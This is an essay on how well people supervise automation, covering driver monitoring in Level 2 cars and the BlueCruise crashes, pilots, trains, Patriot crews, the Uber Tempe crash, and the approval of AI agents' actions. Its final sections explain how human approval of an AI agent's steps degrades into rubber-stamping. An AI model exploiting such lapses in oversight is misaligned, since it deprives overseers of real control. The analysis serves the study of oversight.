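A camera gives more direct evidence of attention. Ford's camera sits on the steering column, and its software uses the driver's eyes and head position to assign each gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instruments, the central screen or the footwell. Only looking at the windscreen counts as attentive. If the driver looks away for five seconds without a break, a warning appears on the instrument panel. A car at 70 miles an hour covers 156 metres in that time. A chime sounds with the warning, or three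 seconds later if the driver is already looking at the panel. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a physical alert, and finally brakes to 10 kilometres an hour or to a stop.

The camera's estimate of gaze direction can be wrong by up to 4.1 degrees. At the distance of the dashboard, that error is less than three inches, so the software can usually tell whether a driver is looking at the windscreen or the central screen. A hundred metres down the road, the error can reach about seven metres, or two motorway lanes, so the camera can't establish whether the driver is looking at a stopped lorry or at the empty lane beside it.

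Ford's camera system checks drivers for distraction but not for drowsiness or alcohol impairment. The car's separate drowsiness detector relies on variations in the driver's steering, so it doesn't work when BlueCruise is steering.

Steering torque and gaze can't show that a driver's mind is wandering if their eyes are on the road. A driver planning dinner looks much like one watching the traffic, and most of the Volvo drivers who hit an obstacle had been looking straight ahead. IIHS's *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* (2020) recommended combining several measures, including gaze, steering adjustments and how quickly the driver responds to reminders. A slow response might indicate that the driver's mind is wandering, but the system can measure it only after issuing a reminder.

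*Habits attitudes and expectations of regular users of partial driving* argues that driver monitoring is only as effective as the safeguards it supports. IIHS recommended that the car respond to a lapse in attention with a brief visual reminder, quickly add a sound or a vibration, and then use both. If these fail, the car should pulse the brakes, then turn on its hazard lights and slow to a stop. The driver should lose access to the system for the rest of the trip after such a stop, or after too many reminders. In 2020 no manufacturer did all of this. Some systems switched themselves off when the driver ignored repeated alerts, which would leave nobody steering if the driver had passed out.

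### A month of Autopilot reminders

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) studied how 14 people who had never used partial automation adapted to this kind of enforcement during a month with a 2020 Tesla Model 3. At the time, Autopilot monitored the driver only through a torque sensor. When the sensor detected no force on the steering wheel for a short time, the display showed an icon of hands on a wheel, a flashing blue light and a written instruction. Drivers could clear the reminder by turning the wheel slightly, tapping the indicator stalk or toggling a dial on the wheel. If they did not, the alarms escalated until the car slowed to a stop and Autopilot became unavailable for the rest of the trip.

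IIHS reports that the volunteers drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. In about half of these cases, they had at least one hand on the wheel but were not turning it enough for the sensor to detect it. They usually responded within about three seconds. Only 72 warnings escalated, fewer than one in fifty. Sixteen of those ended in a lockout, 12 of them with the same driver.

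Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26 per cent and the rate of escalations fell by 64 per cent. A reminder in the fourth week was therefore about 71 per cent less likely to escalate than one in the first week. A carmaker with only the escalation figures might conclude that its drivers had become more attentive, even though the rate of first reminders had risen.

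Recordings showed that drivers looked away, took both hands off the wheel and did other things more often as the weeks went by, during the reminders and in the ten seconds before and after them. They also let go of the wheel again sooner after a reminder stopped.

Drivers had learned that nudging the wheel ended the reminder at once, with almost no effort and without their having to look up. Watching the road without nudging the wheel did not end it. Drivers who were already holding the wheel learned nothing useful about their attention from a reminder, only that they had to push harder. After a few hundred miles, anyone could learn roughly how long the gap between reminders lasted and use that time to read a text.

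This doesn't show that the reminders made people less attentive, because no comparison group drove without them. Two of the three groups in the IIHS and MIT trial of Pilot Assist also became more distracted over their month with the system. Breaking one long lapse into several short ones may help, since longer lapses make a crash more likely. But IIHS points out that if short lapses become frequent enough, the moments of attention between them have little value.

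The study is small, and its results apply most directly to systems that rely on torque alone. But the drivers adapted to the test within a month, so they might also learn to watch the road if that were the only way to pass. A gaze camera comes closer to such a test, because a driver has to look up to pass it.

### Two crashes with a camera watching

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using hands-free BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles within eight days of each other, killing three people. Both cars had cameras that tracked the driver's gaze, and the NTSB recovered their data.

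The first crash happened on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, at 9:48 p.m. on 24 February. The Ford was doing 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone when it hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in clear view for the last 12 seconds. A driver ahead of the Ford had already steered round it. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or swerved, and the car recorded where he looked in the last five seconds before impact.

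| Where the driver looked | Duration | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s | 47 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 13 m |
| Central screen | 1.6 s | 53 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 13 m |
| Central screen | 1.0 s | 33 m |
| Road | 0.2 s | 7 m |

He was following directions to a charging station. None of these glances at the screen reached two seconds, the longest that NHTSA recommends in its guidelines for in-car devices. Each glance at the road reset the car's five-second timer, which required only 0.2 seconds of forward gaze. Under this rule a driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, look up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely, spending 96 per cent of the time looking elsewhere without a warning. The monitoring software classified the San Antonio driver as attentive throughout the five seconds, with medium to high confidence.

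The car warned the driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after its camera had detected him looking away for at least five seconds. NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, although the first of those long glances must have begun slightly before that period.

The second warning came when the Honda was about 270 metres ahead. Hard braking from that speed takes about 80 metres, so the warning was early enough. He presumably looked up, since the alerts did not escalate, but within three seconds he was looking at the screen again. At that distance a stopped car is hard to tell from a moving one, so he may have looked briefly and thought nothing was wrong. The warning could direct his eyes to the road but couldn't keep them there long enough for him to understand what he saw.

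The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. One car had broken down in the left lane of a work zone, and another driver had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit them at 72 miles an hour in a 45 mph zone and killed both of those drivers. This time the camera data showed the Ford's driver looking at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds, and the software rated her attentive with high confidence. But a photograph that the car took two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel.

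NTSB investigators suspected that the driver had been looking at a phone, so they ran a test in a parked car of the same model. They had a driver sit in the same position, hold a phone at the top of the wheel and look at it. Whether he held it upright or sideways, the software recorded him as looking at the windscreen. It correctly recorded most glances at markers just below the windscreen as off the road. The camera sits low on the steering column and can't capture an object between the top of the wheel and the glass, so it can't detect that something is blocking the driver's view.

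The Philadelphia crash is a less clear example of automation complacency than the one in San Antonio. The NTSB estimates that the driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit of 0.08, and she may also have been under the influence of cannabis. Her phone records show no call or text at the time, but investigators had no access to the phone to check for other uses. The car in front of her may also have hidden the stopped cars until it swerved out of the lane at the last moment. A drunk driver might have hit them even without automation, though perhaps not while looking at a phone.

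Ford's design made it more important for the drivers to respond. Above 65 miles an hour, its adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving, because Ford worried that false alarms would cause sudden braking in traffic. The owner's manual doesn't specifically mention this limit. A driver who had often felt the car slow behind moving traffic could reasonably expect it to slow for a stopped car too.

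The NTSB concluded that both drivers had relied too heavily on the automation, and that a timer that brief glances could reset did not effectively reduce distraction. It asked NHTSA to require all new Level 2 cars to have monitoring systems that add up short glances over time, detect whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it, and time their warnings to keep glances away from the road short. It asked Ford to make the same changes in its new vehicles, and to stop drivers from turning off automatic emergency braking while BlueCruise is on. It also asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on designs that keep drivers engaged, so that monitoring isn't the only protection.

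The two BlueCruise crashes show that a camera can misclassify an inattentive driver in two different ways. They can't show how often camera monitoring fails, because nobody investigates the trips on which a warning prevented a crash. BlueCruise was not an especially lax system. IIHS and *Consumer Reports* both rated it favourably against its competitors, and NTSB considers its combination of gaze and torque sensing an improvement on torque sensing alone.

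### Ratings, rules and a recall

Both weaknesses the NTSB found have known remedies. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates the safety of new cars, already tests for them.

| | 2022 Mustang Mach-E | Euro NCAP protocol, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning for one long look away | After 5 seconds | After 3 seconds |
| Limit on repeated short looks away | None | 10 seconds in any 30 |
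| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone at the top of the steering wheel | Not detected | Detected |

The San Antonio driver looked away for 80 per cent of his last five seconds and never looked at the road for two seconds at a time. Under the Euro NCAP criteria, a driver who kept up that pattern would get a warning after 12.5 seconds, whereas Ford's system would never have given one. But a two-second look at the road resets the count, so a driver who alternated such looks with 2.9 seconds of looking away would never get a warning, despite looking away about 59 per cent of the time. The criteria also do not test whether someone looking at the road is thinking about it.

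Euro NCAP's criteria are voluntary, but a car can't earn a top rating without an eye-tracking monitor. The IIHS test protocol, published in March 2024, checks how accurately a system tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects a phone-shaped object in someone's hand, and whether a weight on the wheel can defeat it. IIHS and *Consumer Reports* have judged some of the same vehicles differently, so experts don't yet agree on what makes a good system.

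Since July 2026 the European Union has required all new cars to have a system that tracks the driver's gaze and warns of distraction, whether or not the car is steering itself. UN Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 systems in countries that apply UN vehicle rules, requires them to monitor the driver's engagement and escalate their warnings. China has its own mandatory standard for Level 2 systems. The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring. In 2020 NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop one together, but NHTSA said in 2025 that SAE had shown no interest. NHTSA has continued the research alone.

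American regulators can still treat a particular system as defective and act against it. CarExpert's *Study shows how new car safety tech is driving people to distraction* reports that Tesla recalled 2,031,220 US vehicles in December 2023, after NHTSA found that Autopilot did too little to prevent misuse and that its torque sensor was inadequate. Tesla issued a software update that added warnings. NHTSA later found that some of the changes were optional and that drivers could reverse them. Drivers who dislike interruptions are the most likely to decline such changes, and they may include those who most need them.

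### Giving the driver more to do

Cameras and warnings are meant to make people perform the supervisory role, while other designs change the role itself. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall et al., 2019) sorts the possible solutions into six areas.

1. Avoid the supervisory role altogether.
2. Reduce it, for instance by limiting how long it lasts.
3. Change how it feels to the driver.
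4. Shape behaviour through rewards, training or selection.
5. Support the driver's thinking and understanding of the system.
6. Make better use of information in the driver's surroundings.

Most of the research they surveyed made recommendations in the fifth and sixth areas, and very little recommended avoiding the role.

In 2020, IIHS criticised Autopilot for switching off its lane centring when the driver made a small correction, and several other systems for resisting the driver's steering. Both designs discourage drivers from steering. IIHS recommended shared steering, in which the driver can steer within the lane without switching the system off, and the system pushes back firmly only when the car drifts towards the edge of the road or an occupied lane. It also advised against automatic lane changes without the driver's input, because people lose track of the surrounding traffic when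 they have little part in the manoeuvre.

NTSB cites research by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) in which shared steering improved drivers' engagement. Lowering the force a driver needs to override the system makes the car wander slightly within its lane, which the driver can feel, and this discourages over-reliance. The explanation fits the flight simulation in which people caught more failures when the automation's reliability varied. But because the feature works partly by making the car steer less precisely, carmakers have to trade precision for engagement. Shared steering also helps only drivers who are holding the wheel. BlueCruise allowed it, yet the San Antonio driver was not touching the wheel, and the Philadelphia driver seems only to have been resting her forearms on it.

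Displays are meant to help drivers understand the automation. Showing drivers what the car has detected would give them some sign of an otherwise silent failure. *From Awareness to Intent* tested this with 48 drivers in a simulator. One group saw coloured boxes projected onto the view ahead, around the objects the car had detected. A second saw the car's planned path, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Each driver met six hazards that the car had failed to detect, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. On the displays, the pedestrian would have no box, or the planned path would run straight through the hazard.

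Drivers who saw the boxes rated their awareness of the situation higher than those who saw no display. Drivers who saw the planned path, with or without boxes, trusted the car more. But none of the displays had a statistically significant direct effect on whether drivers took over in time. Drivers failed to take over in 32 of the 218 recorded cases, or about 15 per cent, although all had practised on a silent failure beforehand. They did worse at night and when something initially hid the hazard.

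The researchers found signs of an indirect benefit, since drivers with better awareness took over more successfully. Their experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate direct effect. Even so, a display that raises trust without clearly improving takeovers is worrying in a system that users already trust too much. To benefit from the boxes, a driver must also notice when one is missing, which is itself a rare signal to watch for.

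Training can correct some misunderstandings, which are common. In a survey of owners that NTSB cites, the share who were comfortable treating their Level 2 system as fully self-driving ranged from 12 per cent for one manufacturer to 52 per cent for another. But drivers who know a system's limits may still fail to act on them, as when Volvo's trained drivers hit an obstacle in plain view. The San Antonio driver had owned his car from new, had driven it more than 11,000 miles and understood how BlueCruise worked. NTSB says unfamiliarity played no part in the Philadelphia crash either, though it couldn't establish how well that driver knew the system.

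Mueller, Reagan and Cicchino (2021), in *Addressing driver disengagement and proper system use*, argue that a system should be intuitive enough to use properly with or without training. They also warn that adopting only some of their recommendations could make matters worse. For example, a carmaker that added a gaze camera and then let drivers take their hands off the wheel, as in BlueCruise's hands-free mode, would monitor drivers better but lose the benefits of shared steering.

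### What would show that monitoring works

Most of the evidence for monitoring is about how often drivers get warnings, where they look and whether their hands are on the wheel. The Autopilot study shows that drivers can learn to avoid warnings without watching the road, so these measures aren't enough. A convincing test would have to measure something that the monitor does not, such as crashes or the share of failures that drivers miss when the system gives no warning.

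A carmaker could run such a test through software updates, by introducing stricter monitoring in a randomly chosen half of its cars some months before the rest and comparing the two groups' crashes. Suppose that drivers using the system on motorways crash once every 2 million miles, an invented figure, and that better monitoring would halve the crash rate. The test would need about 65 crashes in total for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That would take about 175 million miles, or 86 miles per car for a fleet the size of the Tesla recall. Detecting a 10 per cent reduction would take nearly 6 billion miles, or about 2,900 per car.

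The comparison should include all driving, not just the miles with the system on, because stricter monitoring may annoy some people into driving manually, which could make them safer or less safe. The trial should also last long enough for drivers to learn how the new monitor responds, as the Tesla drivers did with theirs within a month.

A carmaker has to know about crashes before it can respond to them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, from NTSB. NTSB has now recommended that Level 2 cars automatically notify their makers of serious crashes. In 2017 it also asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report the miles driven with such systems on. NHTSA requires crash reports, but NTSB closed the mileage request in 2026 as not acceptably met.

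A smaller experiment could measure the miss rate directly. Researchers could recruit people who had used a Level 2 car for several months, assign them to different kinds of monitoring, and expose each of them to one unexpected failure on a test track. If many more drivers braked or steered in time under stricter monitoring, that would be strong evidence against the fourth premise. Better cameras would not solve the problem if stricter monitoring kept drivers' eyes on the road but they still waited for the car to act.

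## Supervisors of aircraft, trains, weapons and AI agents

Airline pilots supervise automation for hours at a time, and airline travel is very safe. This looks like a counterexample to the argument against relying on the driver. If pilots can watch an autopilot reliably, the problem with Level 2 may be its untrained drivers rather than the supervisory role.

Pilots differ from drivers in more than training, though. An airliner's crew usually has more time to deal with a fault, and two people monitor the aircraft. The table compares several kinds of supervisor on these and other factors that could affect their performance.

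| Supervised system | Time to act | Selection and training | Second person | Alarms | How often the person acts | Can it stop safely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner in cruise | Often minutes, sometimes seconds | Years, with regular simulator checks | Yes | Many | Several times a flight | No, it must keep flying |
| Train with automatic protection | Seconds to minutes | Months | Seldom in the cab | Yes | Every few minutes | Usually |
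| Patriot missile battery | About a minute | Months | Yes | Yes | Rarely in earnest | It can hold fire, but a real missile may then hit |
| Uber test car, 2018 | 2 to 4 seconds | Three weeks | No longer | Only 0.2 seconds before impact | Occasionally | Yes, but Uber had restricted its braking |
| AI agent that asks for approval | No fixed limit | Often none | Seldom | The request itself | Many times a day | Usually, since it waits |
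| Level 2 car on a motorway | Seconds | A driving licence | No | Often none | Rarely, for hazards | Not always, since a stopped car is itself a hazard |

Supervision works best where the supervisor is one of several safeguards, or where the machine can wait for the supervisor to respond. Selecting and training supervisors makes less difference than one might expect.

### Experienced pilots on watch

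In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet became absorbed in a landing-gear light that had failed to come on because its bulb had burned out, and did not notice that the aircraft was descending into the Florida Everglades. Airlines responded by assigning one pilot to fly and the other to monitor. The monitoring pilot also has to call out certain altitudes as the aircraft climbs or descends.

Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, measured how well pilots monitor a flight. Sixteen working Boeing 747 pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, took turns as monitoring pilot in a full-motion simulator. Each had to call out nine altitudes over three descents, which lasted 16.5 minutes on average. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the flight or about something else. The pilot in the other seat was working with the researchers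 and helped only when asked.

The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25 per cent, and only one pilot made all nine. They did no worse at the end of a descent than at the start, so a vigilance decrement doesn't explain the misses. The monitoring periods may have been too short to produce one, however.

Other duties explain some of the missed callouts. Monitoring pilots made 42 per cent of the callouts that fell due while they were talking or operating equipment, and 82 per cent of those that fell due while they were only monitoring. But they reported unrelated thoughts at 43 per cent of checks when they were only monitoring, compared with 10 per cent when they were busy. Giving supervisors extra tasks to keep them alert may therefore reduce mind-wandering but cause other lapses.

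The pilots had some control over their daydreaming. During the approach to the airport, 84 per cent of their unrelated thoughts fell in the gaps between one assigned altitude and the next. They made 12 of the 13 callouts due just before they reported such a thought. Earlier in the descent, when one altitude followed another without a break, they made only 15 of 22 such callouts. A Level 2 driver has no comparable schedule that shows when it is safe to think about something else.

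The most useful comparison for driving is between pilots in different roles watching the same automation. With the autopilot at its highest setting, the pilot responsible for flying had little more to do by hand than the one monitoring. Yet pilots reported unrelated thoughts at 21 per cent of checks when flying and 41 per cent when monitoring. Feeling in charge seems to help people pay attention even when the automation does the work. This supports telling Level 2 drivers that they are still driving, though they are less likely to feel that they are after the car has steered itself for an hour.

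An earlier experiment by the same pair, *Thoughts in Flight* (2014), examined what pilots do with the time that automation frees. Flight instructors hope that pilots use it to plan ahead. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, 18 experienced pilots flew a simulated arrival into New York, using as much automation as they liked. Pacific Standard's *Automation Has Encouraged the Pilot's Wandering Mind* reports that the share of unrelated thoughts reached 25 per cent when the pilots were not interacting with the automation.

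UC Santa Barbara's *Mission Impossible?*, a press release about the 2015 experiment, claims that even careful selection and training are unlikely to make people better at watching computers. The experiment didn't compare training methods, so it didn't test this claim, and Casner and Schooler themselves suggest that pilots might learn to confine mind-wandering to safer moments. The experiment does show that long experience and an observer in the cockpit did not prevent frequent lapses.

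A missed callout rarely endangers a real flight. The autopilot normally levels off at the altitude the crew has set, an alert sounds if the aircraft strays from it, a controller watches on radar, and the other pilot may notice too. If two pilots each missed a quarter of such events, and their lapses were independent, both would miss only one in sixteen. But one problem can distract the whole crew, as it did over the Everglades. In 2013 an airliner crashed at San Francisco after slowing to an unsafe speed on approach. Nobody noticed in time, although the cockpit held more than the usual two pilots and an instrument in front of them showed the speed.

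The safety of airliners is evidence that a system with many safeguards works, but it does not show that one person can reliably watch one machine, as Level 2 requires.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The crew noticed at once that the automation had stopped, but they failed at the later steps of intervening, which were to understand what was wrong and choose a response.

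Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot switched off when the readings stopped agreeing, and the copilot in the right-hand seat took the controls. The aircraft was still flyable, and the procedure for unreliable airspeed mainly required the crew to maintain a suitable pitch and thrust. Instead, the copilot raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. In less than a minute it was outside the conditions in which it could fly normally. It then stalled, its wings meeting the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.

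| Time after the autopilot switched off | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The copilot takes the controls |
| 31 s | The left-hand speed display becomes valid again |
| 46 s | The stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| About 97 s | The captain returns from his rest break |
| 263 s | The recording ends |

The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. It then stopped as the stall worsened, because the aircraft's computers discarded the angle readings once the measured speed fell below 60 knots. When one of the copilots later pushed the nose down, correctly, the speed readings became valid and the warning started again. An alarm that behaves this way can mislead even a pilot who is listening to it.

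Neither copilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude or handling unreliable airspeed there. This fits Bainbridge's warning about skills that operators stop using. Investigators also attributed the first sharp movements to surprise and shock, but the Flight Safety Foundation quotes them as acknowledging that the persistent nose-up input was harder to explain.

Norman points out that pilots at cruising altitude have time to work out a problem, but their own actions can use up that time. Flight 447 stayed in the air for more than four minutes after the autopilot switched off, but the copilot's actions in the first minute removed most of the chance to recover. Other crews had lost their speed readings in cruise and flown on safely, so the accident doesn't show that pilots generally fail at this. It does show why a takeover request is not enough. The autopilot's warning gave the crew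 everything that on-request readiness assumes a person needs, but they never understood that the aircraft had stalled.

### Trains that stop themselves

Railways have spent more than a century dealing with drivers who might fall asleep, collapse or miss a signal. They have developed three kinds of safeguard, each less dependent on the driver's attention than the one before.

A dead-man's control is a handle or pedal that brakes the train unless the driver holds it in position. It can detect some kinds of collapse but not inattention, and a collapsed driver's body may still hold it in place. This happened at Waterfall, near Sydney, in January 2003. The driver had a heart attack, the weight of his legs kept the pedal down, and the train left the track on a bend. He and six other people died.

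A vigilance device requires a train driver to press a button or move a control at intervals, often of about a minute. If the driver doesn't, a light or buzzer prompts them, and if they still don't respond, the brakes come on. A dead weight can't satisfy the device, but a train travelling at 160 kilometres an hour covers 2.7 kilometres in a minute. Drivers can also come to press the button out of habit.

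British trains had a related system that sounded a horn when a signal ahead was not green. The driver had to cancel the horn, or the train would brake. At Ladbroke Grove in London, in October 1999, a driver cancelled the warning and went through a red signal into the path of an express. Thirty-one people died. The public inquiry gave much of the blame to a badly visible signal and poor driver training, so the crash can't be put down to inattention alone. But the horn had the same weakness as the Autopilot reminders that drivers learned to silence by nudging the wheel, because a person can respond to either without paying attention.

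With automatic train protection, by contrast, equipment on the train receives the speed limit and the distance to the next point where the train must stop, then calculates how much room it needs to brake. A train travelling at speed *v* and braking at a steady rate *b* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*b*). At 160 kilometres an hour and a braking rate of 0.7 metres per second squared, that is about 1.4 kilometres. If the train comes within that distance of a red signal, plus a safety margin, and the driver hasn't braked enough, the system applies the brakes.

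The calculation uses no information about the driver, so for the errors it covers, the driver's miss rate no longer determines whether the train crashes.

Rail makes this unusually easy. The track fixes the train's path, the signalling records whether the next section is occupied, and a stopped train is usually safe because signals hold back the trains behind it. A car on a motorway has none of these advantages. Automatic emergency braking is the nearest equivalent, but it has to recognise the obstacle, and when a Level 2 system fails, it is often because it has not recognised one. Train protection also doesn't normally detect some obstacles, such as a fallen tree or a lorry on a level crossing. The driver still has to watch for those, and at 160 kilometres an hour will often see them too late to stop.

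### Patriot crews in 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and can fire at them automatically. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003 one battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

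The Tornado's descent had matched the system's broad criteria for a missile that homes in on radar. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The crew had to decide before anything was fired, so their role was closer to approval than to the constant readiness of a Level 2 driver. But if the object had been a missile, the crew might have died by holding fire for another minute. A deadline like this removes much of the benefit of asking a person first.

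The crew also had little independent evidence to check the system against, and without such evidence, staying alert does not help a supervisor. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery lacked its usual communications with other units. A driver who doubts a Level 2 car can look through the windscreen, but these soldiers had mainly the system's own label on a screen.

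The second shooting shows how a crew can lose track of what its approval means. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the launchers were on standby, but the system was set to fire automatically. An order to make the launchers ready was therefore enough for it to fire, without a separate order to fire.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's operation was largely automatic because its designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq there were few enemy missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. With so many friendly aircraft, even a very low rate of misclassification could cause a tragedy. The board recommended more operator involvement. John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army for many years, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that a person in the loop is of little use without the expertise to question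 the machine, and that crews had practised routines more than judgement.

### A trained test driver in Tempe

The closest comparison with a Level 2 driver is an operator Uber paid to sit in an automated car and watch it. Uber intended the car's software to reach Level 4, but the software was still under development in 2018, and the operator had to be constantly ready, as a Level 2 driver must be.

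At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

| Time before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Travelling at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
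| 5.6 s | Radar detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Looks up about 1 s before impact |
| 1.2 s | The software recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes for one second | Receives no alert |
| 0.2 s | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
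| 0.02 s | Travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

The software discarded the woman's earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It had no category for pedestrians likely to cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators often encountered such pedestrians and had trained with moving dummies that imitated them.

The operator had been streaming a video on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and one look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. The NTSB calls such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. "Complacency" may be too mild a word for watching a video, but Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and she had little reason to expect this trip to be different.

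The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. The shorter figure is measured from when the car came out of a bend, which left 1.9 seconds to begin braking as hard as possible. The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues predicts that a watchful driver takes about 1.8 seconds on average to respond to an urgent, unannounced failure. By that estimate, the operator's chance of stopping completely was not much better than even, but she could still have saved the woman's life by noticing her sooner, steering, or even braking a little late.

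Her training was better than any car owner's. It lasted at least three weeks and included classroom lessons, emergency exercises on a closed course and supervised driving on public roads. Uber told operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake, and it banned phones. Cameras in the cars pointed at the operator. Supervisors seldom reviewed the video, but they still caught 18 operators using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber fired nine of them and retrained the other nine.

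Uber had meanwhile removed other safeguards. It switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking because their radar might interfere with Uber's. It programmed its own software to pause before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The software also could not brake hard if that would only make an unavoidable collision less severe. About five months before the crash, Uber removed the second operator, who had sat in the passenger seat and recorded events. Each decision had a technical or commercial reason and looked acceptable if the remaining operator was watching the road. In later tests that imitated the crash, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

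After the crash, Uber put two people in each car again, limited the speed to 25 mph and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. A new camera sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds and sent the recording to a supervisor. Uber also corrected the software. In a simulation of the crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original impact. These changes make the operator's lapses both rarer and less likely to kill someone. A private owner of a Level 2 car has some protection against the consequences of a lapse, but no colleague in the passenger seat or supervisor reviewing the video.

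### Approving what an AI agent does

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, for example by editing files, running commands or sending emails. Many agents ask a person before they do something risky. This gives the supervisor a big advantage over a Level 2 driver, because inattention only delays the action, as with the lane changes that BMW's system proposes. The supervisor also has time to look things up or ask a colleague.

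The advantage disappears if people approve requests without thinking, which they might do for two reasons. First, there may be too many requests to check properly. If an agent asks 200 times a day, answering takes 17 minutes at five seconds per request. If a proper check takes two minutes, answering takes nearly seven hours, and the agent saves its user hardly any work. Second, the requests may be too difficult to judge. Someone asked to approve a long command may not know what each part does, and may be using an agent for that reason.

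Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93 per cent of the agent's permission prompts. That doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests may deserve approval. If one request in 1,000 would delete a customer's data, a careful user and a careless one could each approve 930 requests, but only the careful user would have refused the harmful one. As with drivers, the important number is the miss rate, here the share of harmful requests that users approve, and it can't be calculated from the approval rate.

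People also stop approving steps individually. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to watch the agent work and step in when it goes wrong, which moves them from in the loop to on the loop. They have chosen something like the Level 2 driver's job, although an agent's mistakes are often easier to undo than a car's.

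The best evidence on review load comes from software teams. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests completed per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI.

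| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share that a human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an automated tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment about doubled. If all the figures start from the same baseline, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no human reviewed rose ninefold. People checked more pull requests than before, but a smaller share of the total.

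The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly. But someone has to notice a fault before reversing a change, and He and colleagues point out that their measures miss undetected defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Much of the earlier review may still have been unnecessary, or the automated tools may have replaced it well. The company was unusually keen on AI, and reviewing a finished change is easier to schedule than answering an agent every few minutes. The study is good evidence that review falls behind when machines produce more work, but weak evidence about how much harm follows.

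### Laws that require a human overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output, stop it safely and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. High-risk systems include many used for recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Most coding agents fall outside this category, and cars have their own approval rules.

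These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval.

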